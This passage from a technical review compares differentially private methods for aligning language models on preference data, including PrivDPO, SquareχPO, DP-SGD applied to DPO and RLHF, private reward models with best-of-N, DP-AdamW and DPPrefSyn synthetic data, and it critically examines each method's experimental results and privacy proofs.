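where m is the reward margin in favour of y₁. Reversing the label again changes the number in front of the bracket from ψ to ψ − 1, with ψ now equal to σ(−m). A developer could therefore apply PrivDPO's random multiplier to a reward model's loss without changing it, then run PPO on public prompts at no further privacy cost. The method bears DPO's name, but its mathematics requires only a logistic loss on a difference between two scores.

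Randomising the label first is even more general. The correction that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed extends to IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss, because it needs only the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse. Jiang and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't directly extend to relatives of DPO such as IPO.

Their film-review experiment also amounts to a test of label privacy under both DPO and RLHF, because flipping 40% of labels at random is randomised response at ε ≈ 0.41.

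### Tests with up to 32 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues say that most earlier work on private alignment used models with fewer than a billion parameters. They tested PrivDPO on three models of about 3 billion parameters and three public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (161,000 pairs), TL;DR (92,000) and UltraFeedback (64,000). They trained each model for a single pass through the data.

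The main baseline was randomised response followed by training with the ordinary DPO loss. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each policy ranked in the same order as the label.

| Dataset and model | Flipped labels, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Flipped labels, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pythia-2.8B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.5 |
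| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Anthropic, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.0 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 64.9 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-2.8B | 58.7 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
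| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |

PrivDPO did better than the baseline in every row, by an average of 2.1 points at ε = 0.5 and 1.4 points at ε = 1. Most of the results come from one run each, and accuracy varied by about a point between runs in preliminary tests, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The difference in reward margins is much larger. At ε = 1, policies trained on flipped labels reached 20–38% of the average margin of DPO without privacy, while PrivDPO reached 50–88%. This is expected from random flips, which shrink margins more than they disturb rankings.

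PrivDPO probably falls short of DPO's full margin because of the optimiser. PrivDPO's gradient is unbiased, meaning that it equals DPO's when averaged over the random draws, but the experiments used AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Noisier gradients therefore produce smaller steps in the useful direction.

The researchers also tried two general-purpose methods for randomising a number, Duchi's mechanism and the Piecewise mechanism. Both are unbiased, but they allow for a change anywhere between −1 and 1, whereas reversing a preference label always changes the scalar by exactly 1. For the undecided pair at ε = 1, Duchi's mechanism outputs ±2.16, twice the size of PrivDPO's values. Jiang and colleagues write that all the unbiased methods substantially outperform flipped labels. Their figures support this for margins, but flipped labels gave higher ranking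 accuracy than Duchi's mechanism in 11 of 18 comparisons. Removing the bias can evidently reduce ranking accuracy if it adds too much noise.

GPT-4.1 compared the quality of generated responses at ε = 0.5. PrivDPO won 55.5–78.9% of comparisons with the flipped-label baseline and 61.3–86.3% with the model before preference training. It won 40.2–49.6% against DPO without privacy, coming closest to parity on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's labels are machine-generated, so they are only a stand-in for private human judgments.

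The larger models came from the Qwen2.5 family and used Anthropic's data at ε = 0.5. Each cell gives the average margin, then the ranking accuracy.

| Parameters | Flipped labels | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.040 / 58.6% | 0.154 / 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 0.085 / 58.9% | 0.383 / 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 0.081 / 59.1% | 0.388 / 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.056 / 55.5% | 0.358 / 65.2% |

PrivDPO's advantage grew with model size, and training took only slightly longer than ordinary DPO. These figures show that the method works on a 32-billion-parameter model, but the comparison doesn't include non-private versions of the larger models, so it doesn't measure how much privacy reduces quality at that size.

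PrivDPO and rDPO make the same update in a single pass, so these experiments are in effect also the largest tests of rDPO with flipped labels. Results for rDPO outside its original paper had been mixed, but here an equivalent method beat the ordinary loss with every model and dataset, at flip rates of 27% and 38%. However, as in rDPO's own tests, the researchers were evaluating a method they had proposed, and the flips matched the assumed noise exactly.

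### SquareχPO: a bounded loss and a cautious policy

PrivDPO has a guarantee about each gradient but none about the quality of the final policy. *SquareχPO* provides a guarantee about policy quality, and its method changes both the implicit reward and the loss.

DPO's implicit reward is β log u, where u is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. SquareχPO uses β(u + log u), taken from χPO, an earlier variant of DPO. Suppose β is 0.1, the policy has to reach a margin of 1, and the probability of y₂ stays the same. Then y₁ must become about 22,000 times as likely under DPO, but only 8.8 times as likely under SquareχPO. The policy therefore changes much less for the same preference, which gives a direct method the kind of pessimism that had been an advantage of theoretical RLHF algorithms.

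The loss for a randomised label z, written as +1 if it favours y₁ and −1 if it favours y₂, is

[ 2σ(m) − 1 − c(ε) z ]²

If 90% of honest choices favour y₁, the average honest label is 0.8. Randomised response at ε = 1 reduces the average to 0.37, and multiplying by c(1) = 2.16 restores it to 0.8. A squared loss is smallest at the average, so the fitted margin satisfies 2σ(m) − 1 = 0.8, or σ(m) = 90%. Because σ flattens at large margins, a label also loses influence once the policy strongly favours either response, whereas the rDPO loss does not limit a label's influence in this way.

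With n labels, the resulting bound on the policy's shortfall is again proportional to c(ε)/√n, but it requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison. However, the constant grows as e^(2R) if rewards range from 0 to R.

The experiment uses the same kind of financial-advice data and the same model as the test by Zhou and colleagues, with ε = 0.5 and 10% corruption. When corruption came before randomisation, SquareχPO won 67.0% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model and χPO won 64.2%. When corruption came after randomisation, SquareχPO won 60.0% and χPO won 59.8%. With only about 170 test prompts, these gaps could easily be chance. The fine-tuning stage also used the true preferred answers, so the finished policy doesn't have the label privacy that the later stage alone would provide.

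The main version of SquareχPO is a direct method like DPO. A second version drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can handle people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It fits a separate preference model to the randomised labels, then trains the policy on unlabelled responses. Only the first stage uses the private labels, much as in RLHF.

### Private labels in RLHF

*SquareχPO* identifies one earlier theoretical treatment of label privacy in RLHF itself, *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2024). The earlier paper fits an explicit reward model and assumes rewards are linear in known features.

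How much privacy appears to harm the policy also depends on how one measures the policy's performance. The bounds so far concern average reward, but RLHF maximises average reward minus a KL penalty. On that objective, a policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by exactly β × KL(π̂ ‖ π*). For small reward errors, this gap grows with the square of the error.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, the true margin is 1 and β is 0.5. If the reward model overestimates the margin by 0.2, the shortfall on the penalised objective is 0.0034. Halving the overestimate to 0.1 reduces the shortfall to 0.00095, a little over a quarter as much.

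If label privacy makes the reward error proportional to c(ε)/√n, the shortfall on the penalised objective is proportional to c(ε)²/n, provided the data covers the responses well. The shortfall falls faster with n than the reward error does, but offsetting privacy takes c(ε)² times as many pairs under either measure. The derivation uses only the estimated reward and the optimal policy for it, so it also applies to DPO when its implicit reward has the same error.

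### People who label many pairs

All these guarantees protect one label at a time. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs of political answers, always prefers the same side, and randomises every label at ε = 1. About 73 of the 100 recorded labels will favour that side, so anyone who can link the labels to the annotator will learn the annotator's politics almost with certainty.

User-level privacy protects everything that one person contributes. If a person contributes 100 labels and randomised response is the only protection, guaranteeing ε = 1 for the whole set requires ε = 0.01 for each label. Randomised response then flips each label with probability 49.75%, and matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about 40,000 times as many pairs.

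AUP-RLHF, from *Towards User-Level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), addresses user-level privacy for RLHF. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a method for PPO-style training and leave user-level protection for DPO to future work.

*PROPS: Progressively Private Self-Alignment of Large Language Models* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that protects individual preferences by combining mechanisms for label privacy with PATE. PATE trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and releases only noisy versions of their votes. A vote on a preference pair is a label, so in principle it could be used for DPO or to train a reward model.

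Jiang and colleagues object that PROPS is hard to scale because it needs several stages of training. They also point out that it fine-tunes on part of the training data without privacy protection, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee as PrivDPO.

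## Privacy for the whole preference record

Label privacy protects the person who chooses between two responses, but the person who wrote the prompt may have more to lose. Young Hyun Cho and Will Wei Sun, in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago and asks a chatbot about changing medication. The message contains no name, but few people match all its details, and the response repeats some of them.

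Protecting the texts as well as the label is harder because the line along which a pair moves the model's parameters depends on the texts. That line must therefore be private too, so the noise has to cover every direction in which a pair could move the parameters. When the texts are public, the trainer knows the line and only has to randomise one number. Researchers mostly use DP-SGD to protect the whole record, and they can apply it to the DPO loss, to every stage of RLHF, or to the reward model alone.

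### DP-SGD on the DPO loss

DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to its clipping limit, C. A higher limit preserves more of each gradient but requires more noise, so ideally the limit is low and few gradients exceed it.

Cho and Sun argue that DPO makes this difficult. For each response in a pair, the gradient contains ∇ log π(y|x), which equals ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x). A language model can give a response a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so they conclude that this ratio has no general upper bound and that clipping will often be active.

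Frequent clipping biases training. Suppose three pairs would each move a parameter by +1 and a fourth would move it by −5, for an average of −0.5. Clipping at 1 reduces the fourth pair's contribution to −1, so the average becomes +0.5 and the step goes the wrong way. Training over many steps tends to cancel the added noise, which has a mean of zero, but doesn't cancel this bias.

However, a low probability doesn't by itself make the gradient large, because ∇π usually shrinks along with π. In the log-linear model from the regression analysis, the DPO gradient is simply

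−βψ [ φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) ]

If no feature vector is longer than L, this gradient is never longer than 2βL. For a deep network, the trainer can't calculate a useful limit in advance, because every token of a response adds to the gradient and many layers affect each token. A reward model has much the same problem if all its layers are being trained.

Clipping could reduce the harm from wrong labels. If a mislabelled pair has a gradient of length 0.95 and a correct one 0.05, clipping at 0.1 reduces the ratio between them from 19 to 2. However, the noise added for privacy could do more harm than clipping prevents.

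In practice, the noise seems to dominate. Jiang and colleagues trained a DPO policy with DP-SGD at ε = 16 that ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO. Limits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 made no clear difference, and results were similar on three models of about 3 billion parameters. An ε of 16 is also a very weak guarantee, since it allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to more than 99.9999%. PrivDPO, which protects only the labels, lost much less at ε = 0.5.

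DP-SGD also made training of Qwen2.5-3B six times slower. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a baseline that runs DP-SGD on models of up to 8 billion parameters using FSDP2, a newer version of FSDP, which is a standard way of splitting a large model across processors. Jiang and colleagues therefore go too far when they also say that clipping each example's gradient is incompatible with FSDP. The baseline uses ghost clipping, which calculates the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient itself. It still has to divide its private data, half for fine-tuning and half for DPO.

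### Noise at every stage of RLHF

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, developed what they believe was the first private framework for RLHF. They use DP-SGD to fine-tune the model on example answers, to train the reward model on preference pairs, and to train the policy with PPO on a set of prompts.

If one person's data can appear in all three stages, the stages have to share the total ε. Wu and colleagues instead divide the data into three separate parts and assume that each person contributes to only one. Each stage can then use the full ε, but the model is trained on fewer records in that stage.

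Although only the final policy has to be private, the reward model must also be trained with noise, because DP-SGD relies on random batches. If each step uses a random 1% of the records, any one record is usually absent, so a step reveals much less about it. This reasoning would fail if the reward model were trained without noise, because a single preference pair would slightly change the model's scores, and through them the gradient of every PPO batch. If the reward model is private, its scores can be treated as public in the PPO stage.

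PPO needs a change too. Developers usually make several updates on the same batch of responses, four in the software that Wu and colleagues used. Reusing a batch complicates the privacy accounting, so Wu and colleagues pass over each batch once and use much larger batches. This doesn't seem to lower the reward. In a test with GPT-2 at ε = 4, the average reward was 2.74 with one pass, and 2.72, 2.73 and 2.64 with two, four and eight passes.

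The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A public sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so only the fine-tuning and PPO stages needed noise. GPT-2 Medium started with an average reward of −0.28 and reached 2.39 at ε = 1 and 2.93 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 without privacy. The non-private model trained on all the data in both stages, while the private ones used half in each, so part of the gap comes from splitting the data.

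The second task, summarising Reddit posts from TL;DR, also needed a private reward model. The table shows the average reward before and after PPO, as scored by a non-private reward model.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
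| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

At ε = 1, private PPO made all three models worse than the fine-tuned models they started from. At ε = 4 it improved them, but only 20%, 25% and 57% as much as non-private PPO did. Wu and colleagues suggest that summarisation is harder. They also lacked the computing power to train for long, so they made one pass over the prompts instead of the 100 they made on film reviews. The scores don't rise steadily with ε, which they think calls for more tuning.

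DP-GRPO, from *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), avoids the private reward model by training a policy on private prompts whose answers a public checker can score. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm combines them into one gradient before clipping it and adding noise, so each prompt counts as a single record. The method does not provide a way to learn from private human preferences, and it requires users to trust the organisation that holds their prompts.

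### Noise on the reward model alone

The PPO stage needs noise only because its prompts are private. If a developer runs it on public prompts, the reward model is its only link to the preference data. Cho and Sun therefore add noise only to the reward model.

They keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a linear head, a list of weights θ that turns the network's final features into a score, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The gradient of the loss for a pair is then

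−σ(−m) × [ φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) ]

where m is the reward margin. The factor σ(−m) lies between 0 and 1. If no feature vector is longer than L, which a normalisation step can guarantee, the difference between two of them is at most 2L long, the distance between two vectors that point in opposite directions. The whole gradient is therefore never longer than 2L. A trainer who sets the clipping limit to 2L never clips anything, so the only distortion left is noise with a mean of zero.

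The two Reddit summaries have features (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), so their difference has a length of 0.78. At a margin of 0, the gradient has a length of 0.39, far below the limit of 2 when L is 1. The drawback of the guarantee is that DP-SGD scales the noise to the limit, which is about five times the length of this gradient.

Everything after this step is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss, as long as the reference policy and any later prompts don't come from the private data. The reward model can also learn from the full dataset with the full ε. If a task has only a few possible responses, a developer can use the private rewards to calculate the ideal RLHF policy exactly. For text, Cho and Sun use best-of-N sampling, in which the private reward model chooses among N responses from the reference policy. The privacy guarantee covers any number of selections, so leakage doesn't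 build up over many queries as it does with an ordinary reward model.

Best-of-N also limits the damage a faulty reward model can do, because no response can become more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For N = 32 the limit is 32 times, whereas the ideal RLHF policy in the earlier coverage example could make a response 485 million times as likely.

Cho and Sun illustrate the procedure with a single prompt asking for a chief executive's phone number. The system returned an invented number with 2 or 4 candidates, but with 8, 16 or 32 it returned a refusal, which the annotator had preferred.

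### What the theory promises

Cho and Sun prove an upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, measured by average reward minus the KL penalty. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is the sum of a sampling error proportional to d/n and an error from the privacy protection proportional to d/(n²ε²), where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs halves the first term and quarters the second, so privacy accounts for a smaller share of the bound as the dataset grows.

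Randomised labels don't have this advantage, because their factor of c(ε)² applies however large the dataset is. Randomised response hides every label separately, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to sums over many records. DP-SGD is more efficient as a result, but it requires people to trust the organisation with their data.

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound for any record-private method when rewards are linear in the features. It matches the upper bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, once n is larger than about d/ε. For smaller datasets, the best possible rate is unknown. The lower bound applies equally to private DPO, so it doesn't show that DPO must do worse.

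The upper bound requires a large dataset relative to the number of features. Its condition is

n ≥ (32L²/λ) × log(d/ρ)

where ρ is the allowed probability of failure and λ measures how much the features differ in the direction in which they vary least. The squared difference between two feature vectors is at most 4L² over all d directions together, so λ cannot exceed 4L²/d. It follows that n must be at least 8d × log(d/ρ). With the 2,048 features of Gemma-2B-IT, the model in Cho and Sun's main experiment, and a 5% chance of failure, this means about 174,000 pairs. The experiment trained on 32,000, so its results don't have the theorem's backing.

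### A fair test of private DPO?

In that experiment, Cho and Sun used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tested each method on another 8,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ranked in the same order as the label.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on DPO | 51.86 | 51.92 | 51.99 |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.02 | 52.85 | 52.82 |
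| Private reward model alone | 58.93 | 59.44 | 59.69 |

The rows measure different things, so the lead of six to eight points is less decisive than it looks. The last row scores a reward model, while the other two score policies by the total log-probability they give to each response. This puts DPO at a disadvantage, because it trains a policy to change probabilities relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a long preferred response a log-probability of −150 and a short rejected one −80, and training moves these to −145 and −85. DPO's implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the raw log-probability is still higher for the rejected response.

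The linear head also has far fewer trainable parameters (2,049) than the two policies, which each updated 102,400 through LoRA. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and the norm of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At the same noise level per parameter, the total noise would have a norm about seven times as large for each policy as for the linear head. Cho and Sun say that the comparison shows each method in its natural form and isn't meant to match parameter counts. That is reasonable for choosing between complete systems, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning a reward and how much from training a small linear layer. Testing a reward model trained with LoRA, or a DPO policy with about 2,000 trainable parameters, would help to separate the two.

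The experiment also did not clearly preserve the advantage of unclipped gradients, because Cho and Sun set the clipping limit to 1.0 for every method. Features from a typical normalisation layer have a length of about √2,048, or 45, so the reward model's gradients would often have exceeded that limit unless the researchers rescaled the features.

The small head probably also limits the reward model's accuracy, which rose by less than a point when ε went from 0.5 to 2. Cho and Sun attribute this small gain to the fixed features. They didn't train a non-private version, so we don't know how much privacy reduced accuracy. The policy in the second row trained on stored pairs with a PPO-like loss and never generated new responses, so that row doesn't test full private PPO.

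The most important missing result is text quality, since Cho and Sun compared best-of-N answers with those of the private policies only in the phone number example. Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can only choose among answers the reference policy already writes. It also moves computation from training to use, since 32 candidates require about 32 times as much text generation for every query. A developer could instead run PPO with the private reward model on public prompts, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

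Their tests on artificial data offer a better comparison because they measure the policies themselves against a known reward. The table shows each method's average improvement over the reference policy across 30 runs at ε = 1. Negative numbers mean that training made the policy worse.

| β | Pairs | Private reward model alone | Private DPO | Both stages private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | −0.070 | −0.374 | −0.268 |
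| 2 | 1,000 | +0.032 | −0.214 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 100 | −0.096 | −0.118 | −0.166 |
| 1 | 1,000 | +0.064 | +0.064 | +0.034 |
| 0.5 | 100 | −0.135 | +0.013 | −0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | +0.116 | +0.093 | +0.066 |

At β = 2, where the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strongest, private DPO did worse than the reference policy in every run. Higher clipping limits added more noise and made it worse still. But at β = 1 it tied with the private reward model on 1,000 pairs, and at β = 0.5 it beat that model on 100 pairs. DPO usually runs with a β nearer to 0.1, so its failure at β = 2 may be weak evidence about ordinary use. Training a private reward model and then a private policy on separate halves of the data did worse than the reward model alone in all but one row, which supports the argument for adding noise only once.

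### One private optimiser for both methods

*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF more directly by applying the same private optimiser to both. The optimiser, DP-AdamW, clips gradients and adds noise as DP-SGD does, then adapts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients. The noise makes gradients look larger, so DP-AdamW subtracts the noise's known variance before setting the step size.

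Llama-8B, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat were trained on a public instruction dataset with preference annotations, and an existing reward model scored their answers to 300 prompts. DPO generally scored higher than PPO, both with and without privacy. The change from each method's own non-private score is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of privacy, and the table shows this change for DP-AdamW.

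| Model and method | Score without privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, DPO | 1.873 | −0.380 | −0.171 | +0.009 | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| Llama-8B, PPO | 1.842 | −0.342 | −0.200 | +0.003 | +0.012 | +0.012 | −0.059 |
| GPT-2, DPO | 1.451 | −0.355 | −0.167 | −0.028 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.016 |
| GPT-2, PPO | 1.424 | −0.351 | −0.198 | −0.036 | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.059 |
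| DeepSeek 7B, DPO | 1.641 | −0.272 | −0.114 | +0.008 | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| DeepSeek 7B, PPO | 1.616 | −0.272 | −0.114 | +0.007 | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

At ε = 1, PPO's score fell slightly less than DPO's on Llama-8B and GPT-2, while at ε = 2, DPO's fell less. From ε = 3 to 5, privacy had little effect on either method's score. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust under strict privacy, but on Llama-8B at ε = 1, PPO had both the smaller drop and the higher score.

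For DPO on Llama-8B, DP-AdamW led DP-SGD by 0.195 at ε = 3 and by 0.225 without privacy protection, so its lead isn't evidence that it tolerates noise better.

The reported scores may be unreliable. For DeepSeek, the gap between DPO and PPO is either 0.0250 or 0.0254 at all eight values of ε and with all three optimisers. Separate training runs would not normally produce such a constant gap. Every model scored lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 0, even though Chen and colleagues describe ε = 0 as training on almost purely random updates. They do not report variation between runs, and the DPO loss they print omits the reference policy.

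It is also unclear what the reported values of ε guarantee. The algorithm as written clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. The standard accounting tools don't directly apply to the way the algorithm samples batches, so the analysis adds up the privacy loss over passes through the data. However, the experiments are described as using one of those tools.

Cho and Sun's later results are inconclusive about which method degrades more when the policy itself is trained with noise. On Gemma-2B-IT, the two-stage pipeline scored about a point higher than private DPO, but the standard deviations were 1.1 to 1.7 points. On the artificial data, private DPO did better than the two-stage pipeline at β = 1 and 0.5, and worse at β = 2.

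## Private synthetic data, and which privacy methods carry over between alignment methods

A developer who adds noise while training a policy has to add it again for the next policy, and every run on the private records uses up more of the privacy budget. With a private synthetic dataset, the developer uses the records only once, to create artificial preference pairs. By the post-processing rule, training and tuning any number of models on those pairs, with any alignment method, adds no further privacy loss. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Fengyu Gao and Jing Yang tried four clipping limits and six learning rates for their DP-SGD baseline. Strictly speaking, each such trial on private data adds to the privacy loss.

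Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, protects the whole record. They believe it is the first to generate differentially private preference data for aligning language models.

### How DPPrefSyn builds a pair

DPPrefSyn represents texts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture meaning and style. For each private record, a public embedding model converts the prompt and preferred response into one list of 1,024 numbers, and the prompt and rejected response into another. DPPrefSyn subtracts the second list from the first, and the result plays the same role as the feature difference in the regression analysis.

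In the toy version with accuracy and length as features, an annotator who prefers y₁ to y₂ contributes the difference (0.6, −0.5), and one who prefers y₂ contributes (−0.6, 0.5). People with similar tastes should therefore produce differences that point in similar directions. DPPrefSyn uses this to model several tastes at once:

1. A private form of principal component analysis finds the 20 directions in which the differences vary most and reduces each difference to 20 numbers.
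2. A private form of k-means clustering sorts the reduced differences into five groups.
3. DP-SGD trains a linear reward model on each group, which gives five lists of 20 weights.
4. A public language model writes five varied responses to each of a set of public prompts.
5. For each prompt, the algorithm draws one group at random, in proportion to the groups' sizes, and scores the five responses with that group's reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If their scores differ by less than 0.5, the algorithm drops the pair.

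When the total ε is 4, the first two steps use 0.5 each and the reward models use the remaining 3. Because the groups don't overlap, Gao and Yang count the privacy loss from training one reward model instead of five.

The synthetic data contains no private text. The private records influence it only through the 20 directions, the 100 reward weights and the group sizes. This keeps the number of noisy quantities small, but an error in any of them affects many pairs. If noise turned a group's weight on length from −2 to +1, every pair labelled by that group's reward model would have the same bias towards long answers as the LLM judge's labels. Unlike random label flips, this error doesn't average out over more pairs, and a corrected loss can't remove it.

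Grouping also creates a risk when the original labels are wrong. A wrong label reverses the difference, so the record looks like one from a person with the opposite taste. Correct labels would usually outweigh wrong ones in a single reward model, but with five models, the wrong labels could form their own group. That group's reward model would then label its share of the synthetic pairs the wrong way round.

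Gao and Yang's test of the groups doesn't address this problem. They had GPT-4 write two answers to each prompt, one for a primary school pupil and one for a PhD student, and simulated annotators of both types. Clustering without privacy noise produced one group with 95.6% PhD preferences and another with 93.1% pupil preferences. This is close to the easiest case, since the two types of annotator give opposite differences on the same pair.

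### A step missing from the privacy proof

The proof in Gao and Yang's appendix lists three steps that use the private data: the dimension reduction, the clustering and the training of the reward models. But the group sizes in step 5 also come from the private data. The main text calls them a "DP histogram", yet the printed algorithm counts the records in each group without adding noise. The post-processing rule doesn't cover this count, because the count uses the original records again.

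The algorithm also discards any group that contains less than a ninth of the records, so a single record could determine whether a group is kept. The stated privacy guarantee is incomplete unless the software adds noise that the paper doesn't describe.

The gap is probably small, and closing it would add little privacy loss. Replacing one record changes at most two of the counts, each by one. Adding Laplace noise, a standard choice for counts, at ε = 0.1 would typically move each count by about 20, while the five groups in the smallest dataset that Gao and Yang used average about 2,800 records. A cautious version would use the noisy counts both to draw groups and to decide which ones to discard.

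### DPO and PPO with DPPrefSyn

Gao and Yang compared DPO with PPO. Their private data was 14,167 English preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The public prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, and LLaMA-7B-chat generated the responses. Gao and Yang first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses, then applied DPO or PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the preferred response in 712 test pairs, averaged over five runs.

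| Training | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 | Real data without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11% | 2.11% |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.33% | 4.75% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.85% | 8.20% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 10.11% | 7.08% |

DPPrefSyn gave better results than the real pairs with both DPO and PPO, which supports the claim that private synthetic data can work with either method. DPO led PPO by 1.7 points with DPPrefSyn and by 1.1 points on real data, so there is little sign that the synthetic data suits one method better than the other. The 1.7-point lead is about 12 of the 712 answers. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 points for DPO and 0.6 for PPO.

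The experiment cannot show which method copes better with privacy noise, because Gao and Yang report PPO results at only one value of ε. Their PPO setup was also unusual because it used the average score of five reward models, one for each group, whereas each DPO pair reflected the taste of a single group. If one group likes long answers and another likes short ones, the average score barely depends on length, while DPO trains on some pairs that favour long answers and others that favour short ones. Ordinary RLHF would fit one reward model to all the synthetic pairs, which has not been tested.

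### How much of the gain comes from the generator

Private synthetic data beat real data used without any privacy protection on all three datasets. The table shows win rates after DPO, again with Pythia-2.8B.

| Private dataset | Real, ε = 0.5 | Real, no privacy | DPPrefSyn, ε = 0.5 | DPPrefSyn, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 5.65% | 8.20% | 9.86% | 12.36% |
| Anthropic | 35.00% | 38.72% | 55.08% | 57.53% |
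| TL;DR | 59.69% | 64.52% | 67.50% | 72.20% |

DPPrefSyn was already well ahead without privacy noise, so better tolerance of noise explains little of this lead. Moving from no privacy to ε = 0.5 lowered DPPrefSyn's scores by 2.5, 2.5 and 4.7 points on the three datasets, and lowered the scores from training on real data by 2.6, 3.7 and 4.8 points.

Much of the synthetic data's lead comes from its responses. On Anthropic's data at ε = 2, fine-tuning on the synthetic preferred responses alone gave a win rate of 55.2%, and DPO added only 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on real preferred responses gave 31.5%, and DPO added 5.5 points. Pythia may therefore have improved mainly by imitating LLaMA-7B-chat, which requires no private preferences. Gao and Yang's baseline at ε = 0 is Pythia without fine-tuning, so it doesn't test this explanation. Training Pythia on the same generated responses, paired at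 random or by a public reward model, would be a more informative baseline.

Two controls on OpenAssistant at ε = 4 help explain DPPrefSyn's lead over the DP-SGD baseline. In the first, LLaMA-7B-chat wrote the baseline's responses, as it does for DPPrefSyn, and a trained reward model ranked them. The baseline's win rate rose from 6.12% to 9.52%, which closed 3.4 points of the 5.7-point gap. In the second, DPPrefSyn used the OpenAssistant prompts instead of Alpaca's, and its win rate fell from 11.85% to 10.39%. With the same generator and, as far as the description shows, the same prompts, DPPrefSyn leads by only 0.9 points, or about six test answers.

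A larger set of public prompts probably contributes to the remaining advantage. DPPrefSyn won 9.44% of comparisons with 5,000 Alpaca prompts, 9.55% with 10,000 and 11.85% with all 52,000. This is a real benefit of synthetic data, since a private reward model can label as many public prompts as a developer can generate responses for.

Changing the generator can also reverse the result. The next table shows win rates on OpenAssistant after DPO at ε = 4 for three newer models and two generators.

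| Trained model | Before training | DP-SGD on real pairs | DPPrefSyn, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | DPPrefSyn, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.17% | 54.92% | 86.52% | 51.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.30% | 30.06% | 36.24% | 36.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.15% | 45.79% | 60.25% | 42.28% |

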